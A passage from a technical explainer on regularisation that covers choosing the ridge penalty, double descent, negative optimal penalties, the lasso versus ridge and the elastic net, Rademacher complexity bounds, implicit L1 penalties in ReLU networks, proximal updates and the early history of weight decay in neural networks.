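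Another approach is to estimate the true coefficients and the noise variance, then put them into a formula for the best λ. Hoerl and Kennard suggested this for a version of ridge regression with a separate penalty, σ²/αⱼ², for each principal direction. Least squares overestimates the αⱼ², so the first penalties are too small, and Hoerl and Kennard repeated the calculation with the shrunken estimates until the estimates settled. Timmermans and Alvarez use a similar iteration for a single λ. They prove that it converges to the best λ when the noise is small enough and the true coefficients and noise variance are known. In practice they estimate these from one preliminary ridge regression, or from two when there are more predictors than examples. On synthetic data, the resulting λ predicted nearly as well as the best one over a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels.

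### The minimum-norm interpolator

With more parameters than examples, least squares has infinitely many solutions with zero training error. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest L2 norm. It is also what the ridge solution approaches as λ falls to zero:

β = Σ vⱼ · (1/dⱼ) · uⱼᵀy, summing only over directions with dⱼ > 0

For example, suppose the data contain a single point, with x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Of all the solutions, (1, 2) has the smallest norm because it points in the same direction as x. Every other solution is (1, 2) plus a vector perpendicular to x, which increases the norm without changing the fit.

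Gradient descent finds this solution without any penalty. It repeatedly moves the coefficients a small way in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

β ← β + ηXᵀ(y − Xβ)

Each gradient descent step adds a weighted sum of the rows of X to the coefficients. If the coefficients start at zero, they remain a combination of those rows, and only one such combination fits the data exactly. In the example, β moves along the line through (1, 2) until it reaches (1, 2). If β starts at (2, −1), which is perpendicular to x, no step changes that component, and β ends at (3, 1). Hastie and colleagues' proof requires a learning rate η of at most 1/d₁², where d₁ is the largest singular value, so that the steps converge. The argument applies only to models that are linear in their parameters.

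Leave-one-out cross-validation also works for the minimum-norm interpolator, although the shortcut above becomes 0/0, since every residual is zero and every Hᵢᵢ is 1. Writing K for XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between examples, the error on example i becomes

(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

An analyst can therefore compare λ = 0 fairly with positive values. (A model with an unpenalised intercept needs a slightly different formula.)

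### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2018 and named it double descent. Statisticians had long expected a model with as many parameters as examples to predict badly, and one with even more to predict worse.

Hastie and colleagues showed that ordinary linear regression does this too. Write γ for the number of parameters per example, p/n. Assume that the linear model is correct, that the predictors are independent with mean zero and variance one, and that n and p are large. For the minimum-norm solution, which is ordinary least squares when γ is below 1, the average squared distance between the prediction and the true function has two parts:

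| | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| γ < 1 | σ²γ/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| γ > 1 | σ²/(γ − 1) | ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) |

The variance is 9σ² at γ = 0.9, 10σ² at γ = 1.1, and only σ² at γ = 2. It grows without bound as γ approaches 1, because the smallest singular values of X approach zero and the fit divides by them. Above γ = 1, each extra column gives the fit more ways to match the same outcomes with small coefficients. The norm of the fitted coefficients also peaks at γ = 1, which is one reason to plot test error against the norm instead of the parameter count.

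The bias grows as the variance falls. With p coefficients and n examples, the minimum-norm solution captures only the part of the true coefficients that lies in the n directions the data cover. The table below gives the total error in units of σ² when ‖β‖² = 5σ². Its last column uses the best λ, pσ²/‖β‖², which equals Foster's σ²/τ² with τ² set to the average squared coefficient.

| γ | No penalty | Best λ |
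|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 5. Moving up the table corresponds to collecting more examples for a fixed set of predictors. Without a penalty, going from γ = 2 to γ = 1.1 nearly doubles the number of examples but triples the error. With the best λ, the error falls at every step up the table.

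Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this holds for samples of any size, not only very large ones. They assumed Gaussian predictors that are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and a correct linear model. The best λ is then the same for every n, and with it the expected error is the average of

Σ σ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

where the sum runs over all p directions and uses dⱼ = 0 for those without data. Adding an example can't reduce any dⱼ, so no term can rise. A second theorem covers growing models. If the model sees only a random projection of the predictors onto fewer dimensions, adding dimensions never raises the expected error, provided that λ is the best one for each size.

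The assumption that all examples are equally noisy is important. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two predictors, only one of which is active in any example. Outcomes have no noise when the first is active and a lot when the second is. The first coefficient therefore needs almost no penalty and the second needs a strong one, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected error is slightly higher with two examples than with one. For correlated Gaussian predictors with equal noise, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never hurts if λ is optimal, and checked this numerically. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) later established a version of this result for large samples under much weaker assumptions.

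The best λ also removed the peak in experiments where these assumptions did not hold. Hastie fitted smooth curves in nine inputs to 100 examples of a function that the model could not represent exactly. Near 100 parameters, the test error of the unpenalised fit reached about 2,000, but with a well-chosen λ the error stayed fairly flat. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, the error mostly fell as the networks got wider, although no single value was best for every width.

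### When the best λ is zero or negative

Hoerl and Kennard's proof that some positive λ beats least squares requires at least as many examples as predictors. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found that the conclusion can fail when there are many more predictors than examples. They predicted ten clinical chemistry measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 liver genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validation error had a clear minimum at a positive λ. With all 3,116, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ tried, and for four others the error with λ near zero was almost as low as the minimum.

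They reproduced this in a simulation with 64 examples and weakly correlated predictors with equal effects. The best λ was positive with few predictors, crossed zero at about 600 predictors, and was −150 with 1,000.

The explanation is that a large number of low-variance predictors already acts as a ridge penalty. The ridge solution has an equivalent form:

β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

Suppose an analyst adds q columns of random noise to X, each with variance λ/q, and computes the minimum-norm interpolator. Each example's entries in the new columns have a squared norm close to λ, and their inner product with any other example's entries is close to zero. Adding the columns therefore changes XXᵀ to approximately XXᵀ + λI, and Kobak and colleagues proved that the coefficients of the original predictors approach the ridge solution as q grows. The noise columns fit the part of y that the original predictors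 don't explain, using many tiny coefficients that have almost no effect on predictions for new data.

In the simulation with 1,000 predictors, the part of each predictor that is unrelated to the others has variance one. Together they add about 1,000 to the diagonal of XXᵀ, so the fit behaves roughly as if λ were already 1,000. That is too much shrinkage, and a negative λ removes some of it. For data with many pure-noise predictors, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit λ as the usual optimum for the real predictors, pσ²/‖β‖², minus the penalty that the noise predictors already supply.

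A zero or negative optimal λ also requires the true coefficients to point mainly along high-variance directions, because otherwise the low-variance directions carry signal and shrinking them is harmful. If the predictors are uncorrelated with equal variances, or the true coefficients point in a random direction, the best λ is positive even when p exceeds n. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the prediction error for more general combinations of coefficients and variances, and confirms that negative values can be optimal.

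The high-variance case is plausible in practice. For example, thousands of gene measurements may reflect a few underlying processes that also drive the outcome. Hastie and colleagues modelled this by treating each predictor as a noisy measurement of a small number of hidden variables. In their model, adding predictors averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling as p grows beyond n. The best λ approaches zero when there are many more predictors than examples.

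When λ is negative, the shrinkage factor dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ) exceeds 1, and it becomes infinite as λ falls to −dⱼ². Kobak and colleagues saw this effect when they predicted the value of handwritten digits from 2,000 random features of 64 images. In the 80 of 100 training sets where the smallest dⱼ² was above 100, the average error was lowest at λ of about −80. In the other 20, the error became very large at some negative values. A search should therefore include λ = 0 whenever p exceeds n, and any negative candidates should stay well above −dⱼ² for the smallest non-zero dⱼ.

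Cross-validation can also choose among these candidates. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) proved that generalised cross-validation picks a nearly optimal λ from a range that includes zero and safe negative values, when n and p are large and in proportion. Earlier work had shown this for a correct linear model with general correlations between predictors. Shinkyu's proof also allows the true function to be non-linear, as long as the non-linear part becomes negligible as the data grow. In simulations with 100 examples and between 10 and 4,000 predictors, ridge regression tuned this way predicted about as well as with the best λ, and considerably better than the lasso. But every predictor in those simulations had the same effect, which favours ridge regression over the lasso, because the lasso sets some coefficients to zero.

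## Choosing between an L1 and an L2 penalty

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients but almost never makes one exactly zero. The lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, shrinks coefficients and sets some to exactly zero, hence its full name, "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) wanted to combine the stability of ridge regression with the readable results of subset selection, which fits a few predictors by least squares and drops the rest. Subset selection is unstable because it either keeps a predictor or discards it, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model. Geophysicists had proposed the same penalty in 1986.

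### Soft thresholding

The two penalties are easiest to compare when the predictors are uncorrelated and each column has length one, so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. Write b for the least-squares coefficients. The squared error at any other β is then the squared error at b plus ‖β − b‖², so each coefficient is a separate problem. Every singular value is 1, so the shrinkage factor is the same in every direction, and ridge regression divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. For each coefficient, the lasso minimises

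(β − b)² + λ|β|

For positive β the derivative is 2(β − b) + λ, which is zero at β = b − λ/2. That solution is only positive if b is larger than λ/2. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative β, and if b lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at zero. The lasso solution is therefore

β = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ/2, 0)

This operation is known as soft thresholding. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had used it to remove noise from signals shortly before Tibshirani's paper. With λ = 1, the two penalties give:

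| Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The lasso's zeros come from the slope of its penalty near zero. Moving the third coefficient from 0 to −0.01 reduces the squared error by 0.0039. The ridge penalty rises by only 0.0001, so the move lowers the sum of error and penalty. The lasso penalty rises by 0.01, which is more than the reduction in error, so the coefficient stays at 0.

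When predictors are correlated, the lasso has no closed formula, but a similar rule decides which coefficients are zero. A coefficient stays at zero if the inner product of its column with the residuals, y − Xβ, is at most λ/2 in size. Every coefficient is therefore zero once λ reaches twice the largest |xⱼᵀy|, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X, so a search over λ can start there and move down. Cross-validation works as it does for ridge regression, but there is no exact shortcut for computing leave-one-out errors from a single fit, because lasso predictions are not linear in y. Tibshirani used five-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a fifth of the data at a time.

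The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which biases them. On a standard data set, Tibshirani used eight clinical measurements to predict the level of prostate specific antigen in men about to have their prostates removed. The lasso kept three of the eight predictors, the same three as subset selection. But its coefficient for prostate weight was 0.10, compared with 0.25 from subset selection and 0.23 from least squares on all eight. An analyst who wants to estimate effects can use the lasso to choose the predictors and then refit the model by least squares. The refit removes the shrinkage, but its standard errors don't account for the use of the same data to choose the predictors.

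### Corners and the Laplace prior

A hard limit on the norm confines the coefficients to a ball, and the shape of the L1 ball explains why some of them can be exactly zero. For two coefficients, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball, |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t, is a diamond with its corners on the axes. Curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the penalised solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the ball touches it. If that point is a corner of the diamond, one coefficient is zero.

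The solution is often at a corner because many data sets lead to the same corner. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and t = 2.5. The ellipses are then circles, so the solution is the point of the diamond nearest to b. For b = (3, 0.5), that is the corner (2.5, 0). The same corner is nearest to (3, −0.4), (4, 1) and any other b for which b₁ exceeds 2.5 by at least |b₂|. On a disc of radius 2.5, the nearest point to (3, 0.5) is (2.47, 0.41), and the second coefficient is zero only if b₂ is zero.

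The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, with density exp(−|β|/τ)/(2τ). With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable coefficients given the data are the lasso solution with λ = 2σ²/τ. A Laplace distribution has more probability both very close to zero and far from it than a Gaussian with the same variance. If both have variance one, a coefficient lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 13% under the Laplace distribution and 8% under the Gaussian. The probabilities of lying more than 3 from zero are 1.4% and 0.3%, respectively. Hastie concludes that ridge regression suits problems where many variables matter, and the lasso suits problems where few do and those few need less shrinkage.

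A Laplace prior leads to coefficients of exactly zero only because the lasso estimate is the most probable set of coefficients. The Laplace distribution is continuous, so the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero is itself zero, both before and after seeing the data. If we instead averaged the coefficients over their distribution after seeing the data, the results would almost never be zero.

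### Correlated predictors and the elastic net

The lasso can be erratic when predictors are correlated. Applying it to the two thermometers in the vat, with λ = 0.1, gives:

| | Monday's coefficients | Tuesday's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −8 and 10 | 10 and −8 |
| Ridge | 0.98 and 1.00 | 1.01 and 0.99 |
| Lasso | 0 and 1.99 | 2.00 and 0 |

The lasso avoids the huge coefficients, and its predictions are reasonable. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2.2, where the true answer is 4.2, it predicts 4.38 from Monday's data and 4.00 from Tuesday's. But it sets the first thermometer's coefficient to zero on Monday and the second's to zero on Tuesday, although both thermometers matter equally. An engineer who took a zero to mean "no effect" would draw opposite conclusions on the two days about which thermometer matters.

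For identical columns, where ridge regression splits the effect evenly, the lasso has no unique solution: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an L1 norm of 2. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the two penalties. In the form Hastie later used, the elastic net minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ[(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

where ‖β‖₁ is the L1 norm and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. For uncorrelated predictors of length one, it subtracts αλ/2 from the size of each coefficient, sets the small ones to zero, and divides the rest by 1 + (1 − α)λ. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the least-squares coefficients 3, 0.5 and −0.2 become 1.83, 0.17 and 0. In the vat, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, it gives 0.98 and 1.01 on Monday and 1.02 and 0.98 on Tuesday.

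Under the elastic net, strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie named the grouping effect. This is useful in genetics, for example, when a researcher wants to find all the genes in a pathway rather than an arbitrary one of them. The elastic net can also select more than n predictors when p is larger than n, which the lasso cannot. The ridge part of the penalty is equivalent to adding p artificial rows to the data, as described earlier, so the elastic net is a lasso on n + p rows and can keep every predictor.

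More stable coefficients do not guarantee better predictions. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) reran an example that Zou and Hastie had used to show how unstable the lasso's selection is. The elastic net's coefficients were closer to the truth, but the lasso clearly predicted new data better. Someone who only needs predictions should therefore compare the two on held-out data before choosing the elastic net, which has an extra parameter to tune.

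### Where each penalty predicts better

Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated predictors, each of length 1, and the noise variance is 1. In one problem, a single coefficient is 10 and the others are zero. In another, all 100 coefficients are 1. The true coefficient vector has length 10 in both. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimates, with the best λ for each method in each problem.

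| | One coefficient of 10 | 100 coefficients of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100 | 100 |
| Ridge | 50 | 50 |
| Lasso | 6 | 70 |

With uncorrelated predictors of equal length, the error of ridge regression depends only on the length of the true vector, so it is the same in both problems. In the first problem, the lasso can remove nearly all the noise coefficients by subtracting about 2 from the magnitude of every coefficient, which adds little error when the real coefficient is 10. In the second problem, any threshold high enough to remove much of the noise also removes much of the signal.

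Tibshirani's simulations show the same dependence with correlated predictors. The first three each used 20 examples and eight predictors, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring predictors. The fourth used 100 examples and 40 predictors, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Twenty of its coefficients were 2 and the other twenty were zero. The table gives the median squared error of the predictions, with the lasso tuned by a form of generalised cross-validation.

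| True coefficients | Least squares | Subset selection | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5 and 2, five zeros | 2.79 | 2.44 | 1.93 | 3.21 |
| Eight of 0.85 | 6.50 | 9.05 | 4.87 | 2.30 |
| One of 5, seven zeros | 2.89 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 3.53 |
| Twenty of 2, twenty zeros | 137.3 | – | 64.9 | 57.4 |

In Tibshirani's simulations, subset selection did best with one large effect, the lasso with three moderate effects, and ridge regression with many small ones. Tibshirani ranks ridge regression second for three moderate effects in his summary, but the reported errors put it last, behind least squares. The lasso's lead in that setting depends on how it was tuned. With five-fold cross-validation, which Tibshirani used for subset selection and ridge regression, the lasso's error was 2.43, practically the same as subset selection's.

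The last row shows that the lasso isn't always the better choice when some coefficients are probably zero. Half the coefficients in that simulation were zero, but the noise was large, with a standard deviation of 15, and ridge regression still predicted slightly better. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations where most coefficients were zero. Ridge regression did best when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and an estimator similar to the elastic net did best at intermediate signal-to-noise ratios. When the noise in each estimate is larger than the real coefficients, no threshold can separate the two, so selecting variables adds errors.

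*Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for the expected R² of ridge regression (the share of the outcome's variance that the model predicts on new data). In simulations, the lasso's R² was on average 0.162 above the formula's value when only one predictor mattered, and 0.048 below it when the effect was spread over all the predictors. The lasso's advantage in the first case shrank from 0.219 when the predictors were uncorrelated to 0.104 when their correlation was 0.6. For classification with many correlated predictors, *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) recommends ridge regression if prediction is the main aim, and the elastic net if the model must also be reasonably sparse and readable.

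The lasso is better at keeping the important predictors than at finding exactly the right set. In Tibshirani's first simulation, it kept all three real predictors in 95.5% of runs but found the exact set in only 2.5%, because it usually kept some irrelevant ones too. Subset selection found the exact set in 24% of runs but missed at least one real predictor in nearly half. The lasso is therefore a reasonable first filter when missing a real effect is worse than following up a false one.

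Donoho and Johnstone worked out how high the threshold must be to exclude the noise. With p uncorrelated predictors of length one and noise of standard deviation σ, the largest of p pure-noise coefficients is typically about σ√(2 ln p) in size, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 predictors this is 3.7σ. They proved that thresholding at this level has an expected error at most about 2 ln p times that of an ideal selector that knows which true coefficients are larger than the noise. Not knowing which predictors matter therefore multiplies the expected error by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of predictors.

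### How complex are the two balls?

A more general way to compare the penalties is to ask how well the functions inside each ball can fit pure noise. Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and give each a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions F is the best average agreement with the signs that any function in the class can achieve, averaged over the random draws:

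Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because that function's agreement with random signs averages to zero. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity one.

Rademacher complexity limits the generalisation gap. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, use a theorem of Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

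error on new data ≤ training error + 2L · Rad(F) + c√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where the loss lies between 0 and c, and changes by at most L times as much as the prediction does. Because the bound covers every function in the class at once, it still holds for the one that training selects. But the class has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

For linear functions β·x, the complexity is short to derive. Let B be the limit on the norm of the coefficients and R a limit on the size of the inputs. For the L2 ball, the best β points in the same direction as Σ εᵢxᵢ, so the best agreement is B/n times the length of that sum. The random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so if every input has an L2 norm of at most R, the expected length of the sum is at most R√n. This gives

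L2 ball: Rad ≤ BR/√n

For the L1 ball, the best β puts its whole budget B on the coordinate where Σ εᵢxᵢ is largest in size. If no coordinate of any input exceeds R, each of the p sums is typically at most about R√n, and the largest of them has an expected size of at most R√(2n ln 2p). This gives

L1 ball: Rad ≤ BR√(2 ln 2p)/√n

The two bounds measure the inputs differently. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1. The L2 norm of every example is 100, but its largest coordinate is only 1. The bounds for two coefficient vectors are:

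| True coefficients | L2 norm | L1 norm | L2 bound | L1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1, the rest zero | 2.24 | 5 | 224/√n | 22/√n |
| 10,000 of 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100/√n | 445/√n |

In the first row, bringing the complexity down to 0.1 takes about 5 million examples with the L2 ball and about 50,000 with the L1 ball. In the second row, it takes 1 million with the L2 ball and about 20 million with the L1 ball. For k non-zero coefficients of equal size, the L1 norm is √k times the L2 norm, so with these inputs the L1 bound is smaller when k is below about 500.

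*On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) proves lower bounds that match these upper bounds up to a constant factor, so the tenfold difference in the first row mostly reflects a real difference between the classes rather than looseness in one of the bounds. The lasso's actual error will not necessarily be ten times smaller, since training usually picks a function that generalises better than the worst one in the class.

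### Irrelevant inputs

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the advantage of L1 on sparse problems can be a difference in kind. A learning method is rotation-invariant if rotating all the inputs, in both training and test data, leaves its predictions unchanged. Ridge regression has this property because a rotation changes neither the L2 norm of the coefficients nor their inner products with the inputs, provided the coefficients rotate too. Unpenalised least squares and logistic regression with an L2 penalty also have it. (Logistic regression predicts the probability of one of two classes from a linear function of the inputs.)

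Ng's theorem concerns a simple task with p inputs, in which an example belongs to class 1 if its first input exceeds some threshold and to class 0 otherwise. For any rotation-invariant method and any target error rate ε below 1/8, there is a task of this kind on which the method needs at least a constant times p/ε examples to reach that error rate reliably. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

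This is because such a method cannot favour the first input over any other direction. If it could learn from a few examples that only x₁ matters, it could learn equally quickly that any other direction in the p-dimensional space was the only one that mattered. A few examples do not contain enough information to distinguish so many possibilities.

Ng proved that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs at most ln p examples times a polynomial in the number of relevant inputs, the size of their coefficients and 1/ε. The penalty strength need not be known in advance, because the procedure in the proof uses hold-out data to select the limit on the norm from 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

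The complexity bounds show the same rates. With inputs of ±1 and one coefficient of 1, the L2 bound is √(p/n) and the L1 bound is √(2 ln 2p)/√n. Keeping each at 0.1 takes the following numbers of examples:

| Inputs | L2 ball | L1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,520 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 2,900 |

Ng also trained both versions of logistic regression on 100 simulated examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. As the number of irrelevant inputs grew, the L1 version's error hardly changed, but the L2 version's error quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing. The L1 version also had a lower error when three inputs mattered, and when every input mattered but each one half as much as the one before.

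However, the theorem describes the worst case. If the relevant direction is also the one in which the data vary most, ridge regression can find it from few examples. Rotation invariance is an advantage when nobody knows which coordinates would make the problem sparse. For the two thermometers, an engineer could replace x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Ridge regression's predictions would stay the same, but the true coefficients would change from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), so only one variable would matter. The lasso therefore relies on the problem being sparse in the particular variables that someone chose to record.

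### An L2 penalty that acts like L1

In a neural network, an L2 penalty on the weights can have the same effect as an L1 penalty on whole units. Consider a two-layer network whose units use the function max(0, z), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU:

f(x) = Σ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x)

Unit k has a vector of input weights wₖ and one output weight aₖ. Multiplying wₖ by any positive constant c multiplies the unit's value by c, and dividing aₖ by c cancels this exactly. The network computes the same function after this rescaling, but the L2 penalty on the unit changes to

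(a²/c² + c²‖w‖²)/2

The penalty is smallest when c² = |a|/‖w‖, which makes the two terms equal and gives a value of |a|‖w‖. For example, a unit with a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 has a penalty of (100 + 0.01)/2 = 50.005. Rescaling with c = 10 makes |a| and ‖w‖ both equal to 1, which reduces the penalty to 1 without changing the function.

At a minimum of the penalised loss, every unit must be balanced in this way, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the network's function. Minimising the loss plus (λ/2)Σ(aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) therefore gives the same functions as minimising the loss plus λΣ|aₖ|‖wₖ‖. If all the wₖ are rescaled to length one, the second penalty becomes λΣ|aₖ|, a lasso penalty on the output weights. It favours networks in which many units have an output weight of zero and contribute nothing.

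Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, trace an early version of this result to 1998, though it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015. If a unit has several output weights, their L2 norm ‖vₖ‖ replaces |aₖ|. The penalty is then a group lasso, which sums the unsquared L2 norms of groups of parameters and so removes whole groups at a time. The balance between input and output weights also holds for every ReLU unit in a deeper network, but each weight between two hidden layers is an output weight of one unit and an input weight of another, so the penalty no longer splits into a separate term for each unit.

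In a network with a single input x and units of the form a·max(0, wx − b), each unit adds a kink to the fitted curve at x = b/w, where the slope changes by a|w|. If the bias b is not penalised, the L2 penalty on the weights therefore amounts to a penalty on the total change in slope. Parhi and Nowak show that, if the network also has an unpenalised straight-line term, there is always a best solution with fewer units than training examples, however wide the network is.

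The same trick can turn any L1 problem into an L2 problem by writing each coefficient as a product, β = uv, and penalising (u² + v²)/2, whose smallest value for a given β is |β|. The new penalty is smooth, whereas the absolute value has a corner at zero. *spred* (2022) uses this to solve L1-penalised problems in deep learning with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples.

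### Why gradient steps rarely give exact zeros

A solution with exact zeros is only useful if training can reach it. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, explain why adding the slope of an L1 penalty to the gradient rarely makes weights exactly zero. Each step adds an update to the current weight, and two floating-point numbers almost never sum to exactly zero.

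Take the least-squares coefficient of −0.2 from the first example, with λ = 1, for which the lasso solution is exactly 0. Plain gradient descent subtracts η times the derivative of the whole objective:

β ← β − η[2(β − b) + λ sign(β)]

A proximal step splits this in two. It first takes a gradient step on the squared error alone, then applies soft thresholding with a threshold of ηλ. Any value that the penalty would push past zero stops at zero. Starting from −0.2 with η = 0.1, the two procedures give:

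| Step | Plain gradient | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 2 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.024 | 0 |

Plain gradient descent keeps jumping over zero because the slope of the penalty changes sign there without getting smaller. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller but does not produce an exact zero. The proximal version stays at zero because the squared error can move the coefficient by only 0.04 in one step, less than the threshold of 0.1.

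Langford and colleagues point out that simply rounding small weights to zero can discard a weight that is small only because its input is rare and has produced one update so far. Their method, truncated gradient, applies soft thresholding during training, either at every step or with a larger threshold every few steps. They designed it for data sets too large to hold in memory, including one with about a billion input features, where storing only the non-zero weights saves a useful amount of memory.

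The hidden L1 penalty in ReLU networks has a similar problem. The L2 penalty shrinks a useless unit's weights by a constant fraction at each step, so they approach zero without reaching it. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that the theory predicts. The paper's algorithm keeps each unit's input weights at length one and applies a proximal step to its output weights, which can switch off the whole unit. In one comparison, both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but PathProx reached a lower value of the weight decay objective and left fewer units active. Someone who wants a smaller network therefore needs a proximal step or a separate pruning stage.

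Researchers are also looking for penalties that favour zeros more strongly than L1 does. In *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning Rate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start by writing each weight β as a product of K factors. With three factors, for example, an L2 penalty on the factors is equivalent to a penalty on β proportional to |β|^(2/3), which rises more steeply than |β| near zero and more slowly for large coefficients. But the gradient for each factor contains the product of the others, which almost vanishes near zero, so a weight that starts with the wrong sign can get stuck there. Xu and colleagues correct for this by giving each weight its own learning rate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, their method produced considerably sparser networks than an L1 penalty while preserving test accuracy.

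## Applying weight decay in a neural network: plain gradient descent and Adam

In a neural network, the L2 penalty amounts to a small change in each training step. Write L for the loss, w for the weights, and g for the gradient, which lists the derivatives of L with respect to the weights. The usual penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², and its derivative is λw. A step of gradient descent on the loss plus the penalty is therefore

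w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, which is why the method is called weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step removes 0.1%, so a weight with no effect on the loss would halve about every 700 steps. Useful weights don't decay to zero, because the loss gradient g counteracts the decay as they shrink. The two effects balance where g = −λw.

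This λ is scaled differently from the ridge penalty, because a network's loss is usually an average over the examples instead of a sum. For a linear model with the loss ‖y − Xw‖²/(2n), a weight decay of λ gives the same solution as a ridge penalty of nλ. With a million examples, a weight decay of 0.0001 is equivalent to a ridge penalty of 100. The best ridge penalty in Foster's formula, σ²/τ², does not depend on n, so the best weight decay for such a model is proportional to 1/n.

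### Early use in neural networks

Nowlan and Hinton trace simple weight decay to a technical report, *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986). In 1987, Hinton reported that it improves generalisation. Reed and Marks give one reason in *Neural Smithing* (1999), which is that large weights cause sharp transitions in a unit's output. Units of that period passed a weighted sum of their inputs through an S-shaped curve. With a weight of 1, a unit's output rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as its input goes from −1 to 1. With a weight of 10, the same rise happens between −0.1 and 0.1, so a small measurement error can change the output a lot.

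Other researchers mainly wanted smaller networks. Hanson and Pratt (1988), in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, grouped weight decay with ridge regression and other biased methods, but objected that it shrinks large weights at the same rate as small ones. David Rumelhart had suggested replacing the penalty w² with w²/(1 + w²), which levels off for large weights. At w = 0.1 its slope is 0.196, close to the 0.2 of w², but at w = 3 its slope is 0.06, while that of w² is 6.

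Hanson and Pratt applied similar penalties to the total size of the weights of each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output), so that whole units would drop out. In a test on spoken digits with 20 training examples, one of these penalties reduced the average number of hidden units in use from 17 to 12 and improved accuracy on new recordings. The penalties also made training harder. On parity problems, where the correct output depends on whether the input contains an odd number of ones, up to 75% of runs failed to converge in the time allowed.

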